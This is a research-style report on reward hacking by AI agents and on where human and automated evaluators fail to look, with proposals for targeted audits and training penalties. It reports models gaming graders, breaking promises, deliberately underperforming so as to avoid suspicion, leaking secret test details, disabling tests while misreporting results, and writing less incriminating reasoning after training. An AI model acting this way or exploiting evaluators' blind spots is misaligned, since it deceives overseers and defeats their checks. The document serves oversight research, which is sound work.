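This is good evidence that a model's behaviour adapts to what is graded. It also comes closest to showing a shift from an examined segment to an unexamined one, since evidence of hacking became rarer in the reasoning, where the penalty applied, but not in the solutions. But the model needn't have known what the grader could see, because the same hack received less reward when an incriminating sentence accompanied it.

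The incident matters to anyone who uses an agent's reasoning to decide what to inspect. Before disabling the failing test, the shop owner's agent wrote that the test looked outdated, and an evaluator who read that sentence would know to look at the edit. After training like Google's accidental run, the agent might still disable the test but not write the sentence.

### Do models side with the grader?

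Graders mostly reward good work, so a model that does what its grader rewards usually behaves just like one that does what its developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for telling the two apart. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the full results.

The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other's, the two preferences are swapped. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. The researchers then measured

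gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader wants it and leadership doesn't − rate when leadership wants it and the grader doesn't.

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader. Simply telling the model what the grader wants would be a weaker test, because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested and adjust its behaviour.

They applied this to stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then needed that tool to finish the job. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned from documents that the grader rewards completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, a gap of 78 points. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. The late version broke its promise about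 as often before it had seen any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards completion, so those documents did not teach it to break promises. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewards honesty.

The same pattern appeared in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report, and in trivial choices of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The researchers measured the coding-style gaps in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a rate near 0% or 100% can move only slightly before reaching the limit. (On that scale, the promise-breaking gaps would be 4.2 and 0.7.) Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap between the grader and each other authority grew during training, while the gaps between the other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

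The increase was clear for short Python problems but smaller and less consistent for the programming exercises the model solved as an agent, which are closest to the runs this report covers. Released models also go through safety training, which might reduce the tendency. As described earlier, vigji found no such effect in the open model Olmo 3, so the effect may depend on the model or its training.

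Højmark and colleagues also tested models that others had deliberately trained to reward-hack. On one of the style choices, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

These experiments show that beliefs about the grader can change what a model does. They don't involve human evaluators, and the invented documents describe what the grader rewards but not which parts of the work it examines. A version in which the grader reads only final reports, or reads every tool output, would come closer to testing whether models exploit what graders overlook.

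*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* and *Physics of RL* both predict that more varied training favours reward-seeking, which gives some theoretical reason to expect the tendency to grow. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training must be for it to prevail. Each tenfold drop in its initial probability requires about the same proportional increase in variety. Neither prediction is a measurement of a production model.

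### Do models know where nobody looks?

Some models reason about whether anyone will check their work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately handed in a worse solution. Its stated reason was that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This single episode doesn't show how often this happens or whether training made it more common.

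Evidence also comes from inside the models. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found internal patterns that differed between easier-to-hack and harder-to-hack training environments. This difference grew over training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

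Knowing that an environment is easy to hack is close to knowing that its grader misses things. But many of those graders are programs, and their gaps are in what they test. A model could learn those gaps well without learning that a tired reviewer skips the fourth file in a pull request or that a shop owner never opens the test output.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained models in four small environments with built-in loopholes, including a flawed metric and a chance for the model to assess itself. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. This makes it more plausible that a model would also learn to exploit something human evaluators consistently overlook during its training.

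Wen and colleagues' results are weak evidence against deliberate concealment, at least in their models. They tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at detecting a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code on cue, but hardly better than chance at identifying the wrong programs in their own experiment. Their model may not have represented those programs as wrong, in which case it could hardly have been hiding the errors. Or the detector may not work outside the case its designers built it for.

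To show that a model has learned which segments evaluators usually skip, researchers would have to compare its errors in those segments with its errors in the segments evaluators usually read, before and after training. None of these studies made that comparison.

### Is cheating becoming rarer?

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That would be a marked change from earlier in the year. When the evaluation group METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it recorded the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. For example, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests.

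A measured cheating rate is the true rate multiplied by the chance of detection. Suppose testers catch 80% of cheating and measure a rate of 8%, so the true rate is 10%. If the measured rate then falls to 2%, the true rate may have fallen to 2.5%, or it may still be 10% with testers now catching only 20% of cheating. Google's training run is a reason to take the second possibility seriously when testers rely on what models write in their reasoning. That possibility is less of a concern when testers check the work itself.

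Cheating rates also leave out much of what matters to someone who reads only the final report. An agent that forgets to run the tests but reports that they passed has misled its owner without necessarily cheating, while one that disables a test and says so has cheated openly. The more useful figure would be the share of final reports that claim work was finished or tested when the transcript doesn't support the claim. Developers don't seem to publish this figure consistently enough to show a trend across models, so we can't tell from the fall in cheating whether agents' reports have become more reliable.

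## How could a model of evaluator attention guide audits?

A model of evaluator attention could direct audits to the segments where each minute of checking would find the most serious errors that ordinary review missed. An audit re-examines selected runs or segments more thoroughly. The model estimates how likely an evaluator is to catch an error in each segment on first review. Nobody seems to have published a complete model for agent transcripts, but researchers have measured many of its parts in studies of scientific papers, code review and airport security.

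### Inputs and output

The model's inputs are features of a segment that software can compute before anyone reads it. Position matters because code reviewers spend less time on later files, and length matters because few people read 300 lines of test output in full. Segment type distinguishes the final report from reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and edits to test files. Novelty is how much a segment differs from what the evaluator usually sees. It could raise or lower attention, since an unusual command may stand out but people tend to miss rare kinds of target. The last input is whether the final report mentions the segment, because many people open the record only when something in the result looks wrong.

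The output is the detection rate, q. A simple version of the model is a logistic regression:

ln(q/(1 − q)) = b₀ + b₁ × position + b₂ × length + b₃ × type + b₄ × novelty + b₅ × mentioned.

Each feature then multiplies the odds of detection by a fixed factor. Suppose evaluators have even odds of catching an error in a short, early segment that the final report mentions. If a late position halves the odds and the lack of a mention cuts them by another 60%, the odds for a short, late, unmentioned segment are 0.2, a detection rate of 17%.

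One set of coefficients won't fit every error or every evaluator. In Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, position seemed to matter more for the corner case than for the missing "break". A model fitted to people would be wrong for Mohammadi's step-checking judge, which was weakest on the final reply, the part that people tend to read first.

### Why seeded errors are the strongest basis

Researchers could fit the model to gaze records or screen logs, but neither shows what people caught. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta already records how long each engineer views a colleague's code changes and uses this to choose reviewers. If such a log shows that nobody opened a segment, q is zero for that segment. Otherwise, the log gives only an upper limit on q.

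Rahman and colleagues point out that review comments are an unreliable sign of what reviewers caught. A model fitted to those comments would mostly learn where reviewers already look.

Seeded errors let researchers count the misses as well as the catches, and change one feature of a segment at a time.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) does something similar with scientific manuscripts that language models reviewed. In one manuscript, the researchers changed a statement that training and test data did not overlap into a statement that they were the same, but left a correct description elsewhere. A reviewer could catch this by comparing the two passages, much as the shop owner would have to compare the final report with the edit to the test file. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how each factor changed the odds of detection. They grouped the results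 by error because ten reviews of one error provide less information about errors in general than single reviews of ten different errors.

Fitting a model of evaluator attention requires many deliberately inserted errors. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 60% of 90 mistakes that researchers had inserted into AI papers. It found 66.7% of the formula mistakes and 53.8% of the cross-reference mistakes, but with only 90 mistakes in total, that gap could easily be chance. Measuring a detection rate of 20% to within 8 percentage points requires about 100 inserted errors of the same type.

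### Where the next audit minute should go

The attention model covers only one part of the decision. An auditor also needs to know how many errors each type of segment contains, what they cost and how long they take to find. For a batch of runs,

missed cost caught per minute = errors × (1 − q) × cost per error × a / total audit minutes,

where a is the share of the missed errors that the audit catches.

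The table shows this calculation for 1,000 invented runs, assuming audits catch every error (a = 1). An error in a test file counts five times as much as any other, because a disabled test can also hide later faults.

| Segment | Errors | Caught in ordinary review | Missed | Missed cost | Audit minutes per run | Missed cost per 1,000 audit minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final report | 50 | 80% | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
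| Tool outputs | 40 | 20% | 32 | 32 | 8 | 4 |
| Test files | 10 | 10% | 9 | 45 | 2 | 22.5 |

Auditors would check test files first, even though 32 of the 51 missed errors are in tool outputs. With 3,000 minutes, an auditor could check every test file and every final report, which would catch 55 of the 87 units of missed cost. Spending the same time on tool outputs would catch 12 units. A whole run takes 11 minutes to audit, so the auditor could instead check 273 runs chosen at random, which would catch about 24 units.

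The ranking depends heavily on the cost estimate. If an error in a test file cost no more than any other error, test files would drop to 4.5 per 1,000 minutes and final reports would rank first. Final reports would also rank first if audits caught fewer than 44% of the errors in test files but all of those in final reports.

Real audits miss errors. *One note in three* (2026), a count of mistakes in medical notes written by AI, cites a software vendor's comparison on one set of notes. Clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. The vendor has an interest in this result, and some of the extra findings may be false alarms. An auditor who reads the same way as the first evaluator will probably miss many of the same errors.

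A team that decides where to audit from the raw count of errors it has caught will audit the wrong places. In the example, ordinary review catches 40 errors in final reports, 8 in tool outputs and 1 in test files, so test files look nearly free of errors. Dividing each count by its detection rate gives the true totals of 50, 40 and 10. This correction is unreliable when detection is rare. If evaluators catch each test-file error 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that they catch none of the ten, and the corrected estimate would then be zero.

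### Why some audits must stay random

Audits that always follow the model can't reveal its worst mistakes. If the model wrongly rates a type of segment as safe, nobody audits it, and no evidence turns up to correct the rating. Auditors should therefore pick some whole runs at random to audit. If audit results feed into training, agents could also learn to exploit the segments that a fixed audit pattern always skips.

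Random audits also let auditors estimate how common a problem is. The UK AI Security Institute lists the lack of a sampling procedure for this as a limitation of its study of 6,390 transcripts. If an auditor thoroughly checks 100 random runs and finds no instance of a problem, they can be 95% confident that it affects no more than about 3% of runs, which could still mean 30 cases in a batch of 1,000.

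In the worked example, setting aside 300 of the 3,000 minutes would allow evaluators to review 27 randomly chosen runs and would reduce the cost caught from 55 to about 53. That reduction is small, but finding no new kind of problem in those 27 runs would only rule out problems that affect more than about 11% of runs.

Random selection can give some steps a higher chance of being checked than others. An auditor could check every edit to a test file and a random 5% of web searches, then count each error found in a search as 20 when estimating the total number of errors.

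### Estimating the errors that two reviews both missed

Two independent reviews of the same material can show roughly how many errors remain. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors, so presumably found about half of all errors. That puts the total at about 30:

estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

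Together they found 25 different errors, so about five remain. With such small counts, the total could plausibly be from 25 to about 36. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations from the overlap between two catches.

The estimate is too low when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. For example, a batch might have 50 errors, half in final reports, where each reviewer catches 80% of them, and half in test output, where each catches 10%. Each reviewer would find 22.5 errors on average, with about 16 in common, and the formula would give a total of about 31. The reviewers in this example never consult each other, so the estimate is low only because the same errors are hard for both.

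Making a separate estimate for each type of segment would fix this in principle, but the two reviewers would usually have no test-output errors in common, so the formula would divide by zero. If neither reviewer opens the test output, no calculation based on their lists can reveal what is in it.

Overlap can also be too small. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) compared comments on scientific papers and found that people and AI systems flagged largely different paragraphs. They may have been commenting on different kinds of problem, so the small overlap doesn't necessarily mean that a huge number of errors went undiscovered. The method works only if both reviewers are looking for the same things.

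Combining different reviewers finds more errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers planted 100 errors in ten papers. The best AI system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. However, pooling the systems also combines their false alarms. Tests like this could show how far off the two-review estimate is, because the researchers know the true total.

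An agent can also claim to have used capture-recapture without doing so. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an agent that was instructed to use capture-recapture to estimate how many distinct useful documents a set of sources held. The agent named the method but scaled up from a small sample instead. An AI critic noticed this, and also noticed that the agent had never used some downloaded data on duplicates. Someone who checked only for the name of the method would have passed the run.

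### How testers search transcripts today

The staff of the UK AI Security Institute began their study by reading a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks, and noticed that one model often refused to take part. They then counted the messages in every transcript and found that about 30% of this model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long. In those transcripts, 95% of the model's messages were some version of an apology and a refusal, mostly entered through the tool for submitting answers. The staff learned what to look for by reading a few transcripts, then used a simple count to measure how common it was.

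They also had a language model label individual messages from ten solved and ten unsolved tasks, but assumed the labels were accurate without checking them. Because the initial reading covered only failures, it couldn't have revealed an agent that passed by cheating.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives a seven-step procedure for this kind of work: define the question, organise the transcripts, read some of them, choose signals to look for, build a scanner, validate it and use the results. A scanner is an automated search for a pattern, by keyword or with a language model. CAISI, the US centre that searches its own tests for cheating, contributed to the paper.

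Their advice on choosing transcripts amounts to an informal attention model. They suggest sampling runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut, and oversampling rare but important cases. They also suggest reading only the start and end of some transcripts to get through more of them. Reading only those parts would miss the shop owner's problem, because the agent disabled the test in the middle of the run.

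In a worked example from Dubois and colleagues, a keyword search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed refusals that used other words. A language-model scanner agreed with a researcher's labels 99% of the time. However, refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and Dubois and colleagues list how transcript length affects scanners as an open question. To learn what a scanner misses, they recommend checking a sample of the transcripts it did not flag.

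The procedure uses Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that the UK AI Security Institute built with Meridian Labs. According to the institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, the tool can run scanners over thousands of transcripts in parallel. Even a crude scanner can change which audits are worthwhile. If only 200 of the 1,000 runs in the worked example edited a test file, a keyword search could pick them out. Auditing the test files would then take 400 minutes instead of 2,000, and the missed cost per 1,000 minutes of auditing would rise from 22.5 to 112.5.

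*From Scores to Process Evidence*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, described a method that leaves more of the judgment to experts. According to the abstract, experts first define what the test is meant to show, what counts as success and which milestones matter. Scanners and AI judges then produce a short account of the run and its key decisions, with links to the evidence. The abstract gives no detection rates and lists the validity of these signals as an open question. Detection rates would be worth measuring, since the redesigned Microsoft interface built around requirements and assumptions made people faster without helping them catch more wrong answers.

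### Which remedies have raised detection?

Reminding restaurant inspectors what to check has increased the number of problems they find. Florida gave its hygiene inspectors a handheld device that reminded them of 1,000 possible violations. Using six years of inspection records, Jin and Lee (2013) found in *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance* that the device led to 11% more detected violations. Nobody knew the true number of violations, so the share that inspectors caught is unknown. The equivalent for transcripts would be a list of questions, such as whether the agent changed, skipped or deleted a test. Specific instructions also changed what Mohammadi's AI judge caught.

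In experiments, reading order has also affected which defects reviewers find. Bouraffa and colleagues describe a study by Spadini and colleagues in which 93 developers did more than 150 reviews. Those who started with the test files found a larger share of the defects in the tests and at least as large a share of the defects in the rest of the code. This is about the most relevant result available for an owner worried about disabled tests.

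The evidence for putting the files that most need review first is weaker. In *An Empirical Study on Code Review Activity Prediction*, Olewicki, Habchi and Adams (2024) had 29 developers at one company review changes of five files each. The files were listed either alphabetically or with the "hot-spots" first, meaning files that earlier reviewers had commented on or that the author later revised.

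| Measure | Alphabetical order | Hot-spots first |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 28 | 27 |
| Comments per review | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Hot-spot files that received a comment | 18 of 88 (20%) | 23 of 80 (29%) |
| Comments on the last two files | 25 | 9 |
| Median time | 11.4 minutes | 11.4 minutes |

Comments rose by 23% with no increase in median time. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference in hot-spots found includes zero, running from about −5 to 21 percentage points, even if we treat every file as independent. A hot-spot isn't necessarily a defect, since a question about naming counts as a comment.

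The researchers also used known hot-spots instead of predicted ones. Their separate prediction models moved more hot-spots towards the top than alphabetical order did, but no reviewer worked with the predicted order. A wrong prediction could do harm by putting a faulty file at the bottom of the list, where the developers left few comments. The models also learn partly from past comments, so they may rank a file low because earlier reviewers neglected it.

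Meta tested the use of predictions in a much larger randomised trial. A language model scored code changes by their risk of causing a serious failure. Paraspatki and colleagues took over 15,000 changes in the riskiest 5% and compared ordinary review with a process that added a recommended reviewer and warned authors who tried to merge without resolving the risk. The new process led to more comments and revisions. The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45%. A risk score can therefore direct attention with little extra reviewing time, but the trial doesn't show whether reviewers caught more defects, because the main measure of improvement was the same score that had triggered the extra review.

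### Known threats and rotation in baggage screening

Airports run the largest seeded-error programmes. A system adds stored images of guns, knives or bombs to a small share of the x-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener reacts. A screener who presses the alarm button learns immediately whether the threat was artificial and, if it was, inspects the bag again without it. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million insertions shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

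The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the artificial threats had about 46% higher odds of catching these items. But screeners caught a larger share of the artificial threats than of the real items, possibly because some of the inserted images look fake.

Detection rates measured with seeded errors in transcripts could be too high in the same way. The overestimate would matter most where the measured rate is high. If evaluators actually caught 60% of the errors in final reports instead of 80%, the number missed would double from 10 to 20, and final reports would be almost as urgent to audit as test files. If they caught 5% of the errors in test files instead of 10%, the number missed would rise only from 9 to 9.5.

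Buser and colleagues needed about 100 insertions per screener to roughly separate good screeners from weak ones, and nearly 200 by the end of the study, when most screeners were doing well. An evaluator who reads 20 transcripts a day, with an error seeded in 3% of them, would take about 167 working days to see 100 seeded errors. A company could get useful figures for each type of segment much sooner by pooling its evaluators' results.

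Inserted threats are also meant to improve detection by making targets less rare and giving screeners feedback. This study can't confirm that they do, because it had no comparison group without them. Scores rose over the four years, but screeners may have come to recognise the stored images. Insertion could even reduce detection if screeners assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no artificial threat.

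The screeners also rotated between four positions at the checkpoint, usually about every 20 minutes. Buser and colleagues did not test whether this helped. Rotation might help people who approve agents' requests for hours, since Anthropic's testers rejected fewer dangerous commands later in a session. It would not correct a habit that all evaluators share, such as skipping test output. To address that, a team could start each evaluator on a different segment, so that at least one person reads each segment first.

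## How could knowledge of evaluator attention improve training data and rewards?

The best-supported way to use knowledge of evaluator attention is to check a small share of a model's work thoroughly while it trains. In experiments with small models, well-chosen checks nearly eliminated reward hacking. Gaze and mouse data have made reward models better at predicting which answer people prefer, but those preferences were already affected by what people skipped. Most proposals for redesigning the rating task are untested.

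### Collecting better judgments

De Langis and colleagues suggest, but did not test, asking raters comprehension questions about the later part of each answer, which raters tend to skip. Chang and colleagues required workers to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation and then summarise it, and used the summaries to help decide whose data to exclude. Screening like this removes careless raters but doesn't make the others read to the end.

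Randomising the layout can keep position from favouring one answer, but raters can still skip the end of both. De Langis and colleagues randomly chose which answer appeared on which side, and found no significant bias towards either position (p = 0.59). The steps of a transcript have to stay in order, but raters, like auditors, could start reading at different segments. This might help even if they catch no more errors in total, because training favours neglecting particular parts of a task only if raters consistently overlook those parts. Nobody seems to have tested this on agent transcripts.

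A team could also assign each rater to particular segments, so that somebody has to read the test output. PreferRead and IFLLM don't test this, since every rater received the whole item. But a rater who sees only the edit to a test file can't notice that the final report misdescribes it. It would be better to give each rater a claim together with the segments that should support it.

Step-level labels have been used more. Fan and colleagues showed that collecting them is feasible for runs of moderate length. Such labels force the evaluator to consider each step, but it can still miss a false statement in the final reply, as Mohammadi's step-checking judge did.

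The remaining proposal is to record which parts the rater examined and apply the verdict only to those. Existing studies use a cruder version. De Langis and colleagues discarded the 1.9% of trials in which the rater read less than 10% of the words, but they still applied every verdict they kept to both answers in full.

Suppose the shop owner reads only the plan and the final report, then approves the run. Ordinary training makes every step of the run more likely, including the edit that disabled the test. If the approval counted only for what the owner read, training would not reward the edit, but it would still reward the misleading report, and disabling tests makes such reports easier to write. To prevent this, approval of a claim would have to count only if the owner had also opened the evidence for it.

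### Gaze and mouse data as a training signal

Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, built GazeReward, a reward model that receives estimated eye movements along with the text. They didn't track any raters' eyes, but used two existing programs, built from recordings of people reading ordinary English, to estimate measures such as how long a reader would look at each word. GazeReward converts these estimates into the same form as its internal representation of the text, then either adds them to that representation or places them in front of it.

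Adding gaze to the reward models raised their accuracy on two sets of human preferences. On one test set of 416 pairs, the largest gain was from 65.5% to 71.5%, or about 25 more correct pairs. On RewardBench, a broader test of reward models, one model went from 41.2% to 60.5%. Guessing would score about 50%, so much of that gain reflects a poor baseline.

The programs calculate their estimates from the same text the reward model receives, so the estimates can't show what a particular rater read or missed. They may just help a reward model learn from a small dataset, which here had about 6,000 pairs. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues did not use GazeReward to train a chatbot.

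Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a reward model. It trains a language model on pairs of texts, raising the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one, with the model's original probabilities as the reference point. Kiegeland et al. (2024), in *The Pupil Becomes the Master*, used eye-tracking feedback with DPO to control the sentiment of a model's writing. Bondar, Reich and Jäger (2025), in *AlEYEgnment*, used recorded gaze to teach a model to recognise ungrammatical sentences. They added a term to the quantity that DPO minimises:

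total loss = DPO loss + α × cos(h₁, h₀) × ‖g₁ − g₀‖.

Here h₁ and h₀ are the model's internal representations of a grammatical sentence and its ungrammatical counterpart, g₁ and g₀ describe how people's eyes moved over them, and α sets the strength of the term. The term is large when the model represents the two sentences alike but people read them differently. If the similarity between the representations is 0.9 and the gaze distance is 2, the term is 1.8α. Reducing the similarity to 0.2 lowers it to 0.4α. The gaze distance stays fixed during training, so it acts as a weight that is largest for the pairs people read most differently.

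Training on only 153 sentence pairs with ordinary DPO lowered the model's accuracy from 76.6% to 72.6%, while the gaze version raised it to 80.2%. But when Bondar and colleagues dropped the gaze distance and kept the penalty for similar representations, accuracy was 76.2%, so nearly half of the advantage over ordinary DPO did not come from gaze. Adding synthetic gaze for 30 more pairs made almost no difference. Spotting bad grammar in a single sentence is also very different from judging an agent's run.

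The IFLLM data come closer, because Chang and colleagues recorded the gaze and mouse movements of the same people who stated the preferences. Their reward model uses features such as how far someone read and how long they spent on each answer. It predicted 64.2% of preferences correctly, against 55.5% for a model given only the text. The 64.2% is probably inflated, because the researchers selected the 50 most useful features using the same comparisons on which they measured accuracy. With all features, accuracy was 60.7%.

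| Study | Added signal | Task | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | Synthetic gaze | Predict preferences in OASST1 | 65.5–66.3% | 70.2–71.5% |
| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | Synthetic gaze | Predict preferences in HelpSteer2 | 53.3–54.7% | 58.7–62.4% |
| Bondar and colleagues | Recorded gaze | Judge grammar, familiar kinds of sentence | 72.6% | 80.2% |
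| Bondar and colleagues | Recorded gaze | Judge grammar, unfamiliar kinds | 67.2% | 79.3% |
| Chang and colleagues | Recorded gaze and mouse | Predict users' preferences | 55.5% | 64.2% |

(The ranges cover three reward models, each in its best version. The baseline for grammar is ordinary DPO.)

Chang and colleagues then used their reward models' predictions to train eight small language models with DPO, and an AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 10. Predictions from text alone raised the average score by 0.12. The gain was 0.19 when the reward models also used mouse and gaze data, and 0.35 when they used mouse data without gaze, with standard errors of about 0.05. The paper emphasises that the gain nearly tripled, from 0.12 to 0.35, but this result came without gaze data, even though the reward models were most accurate with both mouse and gaze data.

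This kind of reward model also needs a person to read every answer it scores, because its input includes the reading behaviour. People would therefore have to read the new answers produced in each round of training.

### Rewarding what draws the eye

If an answer gets a higher reward when evaluators read further into it, a model can benefit by making the visible text more inviting, but it gains nothing from taking care with tool outputs that nobody opens. The shop owner's agent would learn to write a more inviting final report, which would strengthen the bias that audits try to correct.

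Chang and colleagues use reading to predict what people prefer rather than rewarding it for its own sake, so their reward model should inherit people's blind spots without necessarily adding new ones. Accuracy at predicting preferences can't show whether those blind spots matter, because if raters overlook disabled tests, a reward model that doesn't penalize them will match the raters more closely than one that does.

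Training on reading behaviour could also favour short answers, which people finish more easily. After training on the mouse-based predictions, the models' answers were about 11% shorter. But training on people's stated preferences also shortened them, by 9%, so the reading data may not be responsible.

Gaze could instead show which labels to trust less. In the image study, Papadopoulos and colleagues distinguished confident choices from uncertain ones with 66% accuracy by counting how often someone looked back and forth between the two images. Always guessing "uncertain" would have been 55% accurate, and using response time alone was 58% accurate. The researchers propose giving uncertain labels less weight, removing them, or sending them for a second review.

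Removing the flagged labels would be wasteful because the method is only 66% accurate. If it is equally accurate for confident and uncertain choices, it would flag about 52% of the labels, and removing them would raise the share of confident choices from 45% to 61%. The removed labels would include many close comparisons, from which a reward model can learn the most. Giving the flagged labels a second review would be a better use of the method because it keeps those comparisons.

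A more serious problem is that a rater can read poorly without showing low confidence. A rater who reads only the opening paragraph of each answer before choosing has little reason to switch between them, so a weighting based on switching could give that verdict extra influence. De Langis and colleagues suggest flagging abnormally fast reading as possible low quality, which would catch some of these cases. They also suggest treating repeated re-reading as a sign of low confidence, but looping between the answers would be a better warning sign, since their data associated looping with disagreement and re-reading with agreement.

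### Checking a few answers during training

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. The model writes a group of answers, and each receives a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Some versions also divide this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

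Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied training in which a weaker verifier checks every answer and a strong verifier can check only some. A hack here is an answer that passes the weaker check but fails the strong one. If the reward is *a* for a pass and *b* for a failure, they give a caught hack 2*b* − *a*, which is −1 when *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.

The table shows why this works better than treating a caught hack as an ordinary failure. In a group of four answers, one is a hack and the other three fail the quick check.

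| Treatment of the hack | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Not caught | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |
| Caught, given b | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Caught, given 2b − a | −1, 0, 0, 0 | −0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

Giving a detected hack the same reward as a failure only stops training from reinforcing it. A reward of −1 discourages the hack as strongly as training would otherwise have reinforced it, which can offset some of the reinforcement from hacks that nobody catches.

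The method checks the groups with the fewest passes first. In a group of 16 where all k passing answers are hacks, each hack has an advantage of 1 − k/16. That is 0.875 if two answers pass and 0.25 if twelve do, so a check in the first group reverses 3.5 times as much reinforcement of hacking. The value of any audit depends on how many errors ordinary review misses and how much harm they do, but in training it also depends on how strongly the error would be reinforced.

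In the main experiment, a model with 4 billion parameters solved programming problems. It could cheat by supplying its own test function, which the basic verifier ran in place of the real tests. At the start, about a quarter of its answers were hacks. Li and colleagues trained it for another 40 steps, checking at most a third of the passing answers, and repeated this with three random seeds.

| Which passing answers got a strong check | Hacks in the last ten steps |
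|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Random single answers | 46–56% |
| Random whole groups | 36–52% |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | near zero |

All the audits in this table used the same penalty. Checking the groups with the fewest passes also needed about half as many strong checks as either random method, because the budget shrinks as hacking disappears and fewer answers pass. The penalty mattered as much as the choice of which groups to check. Checking the eight lowest-pass groups at each step but giving caught hacks the ordinary failure reward still left hacks in 46% of late answers.

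Stopping the hacking did not measurably improve the model's accuracy on new programming problems. In a second task, a model with 3 billion parameters had to combine given numbers to reach a target. Its accuracy was 5.3 points higher than with random groups, though this comparison used one seed.

A team training an agent could adapt this by using approval of the final report as the quick check and a full reading of the transcript as the strong one. Suppose the agent tries to fix the refund problem 16 times and claims in only two of its final reports that all tests pass. An auditor should read those two transcripts first. One of them may contain a real solution to a hard problem, and the audit would then leave its reward unchanged.

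Nobody has tested this version, and the conditions would be harder. The strong verifiers in these experiments were reliable programs that took little compute to run, whereas people who audit transcripts miss things. The experiments also used small models and short runs that began after hacking had appeared, so hacking might return with longer training or larger models.

### When a correction also harms correct work

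Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) explain in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* why training needs information from outside the verifier. In RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), a program checks the answers. Let p be the share of answers the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are hacks. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). If p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 30% to 50%, the average reward increases but the share of correct answers falls from 35% to 30%.

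The verifier gives the same reward to correct answers and hacks. Swapping the two groups would leave the full training record unchanged, so a correction based only on that record can't guarantee that it will reduce hacks without also reducing correct answers. The same problem arises with raters who judge only the final report, and collecting more of their verdicts won't show which approved runs have a disabled test.

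Audits supply the missing information, but penalising the hacks they find can also suppress correct answers, because the two often share features. For example, an agent that disables a test and one that properly updates an outdated test both edit the test file, so training against the first may discourage the second.

Moya and colleagues express this with gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters most quickly makes something more likely. In an invented example with two parameters, the gradient for hacks is (3, 1) and the gradient for correct answers is (1, 2). Their dot product is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. Because it is positive, a small step directly against the hack gradient also makes correct answers less likely.

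Ordinary training on the verifier's reward follows the sum of the two gradients, (4, 3). It raises the probability of hacks at a rate of 15 and of correct answers at a rate of 10. Subtracting λ times the hack gradient changes these rates to 15 − 10λ and 10 − 5λ. If λ is below 1.5, hacks still become more likely. Between 1.5 and 2, hacks become less likely and correct answers more likely. Above 2, the penalty is so large that correct answers become less likely too.

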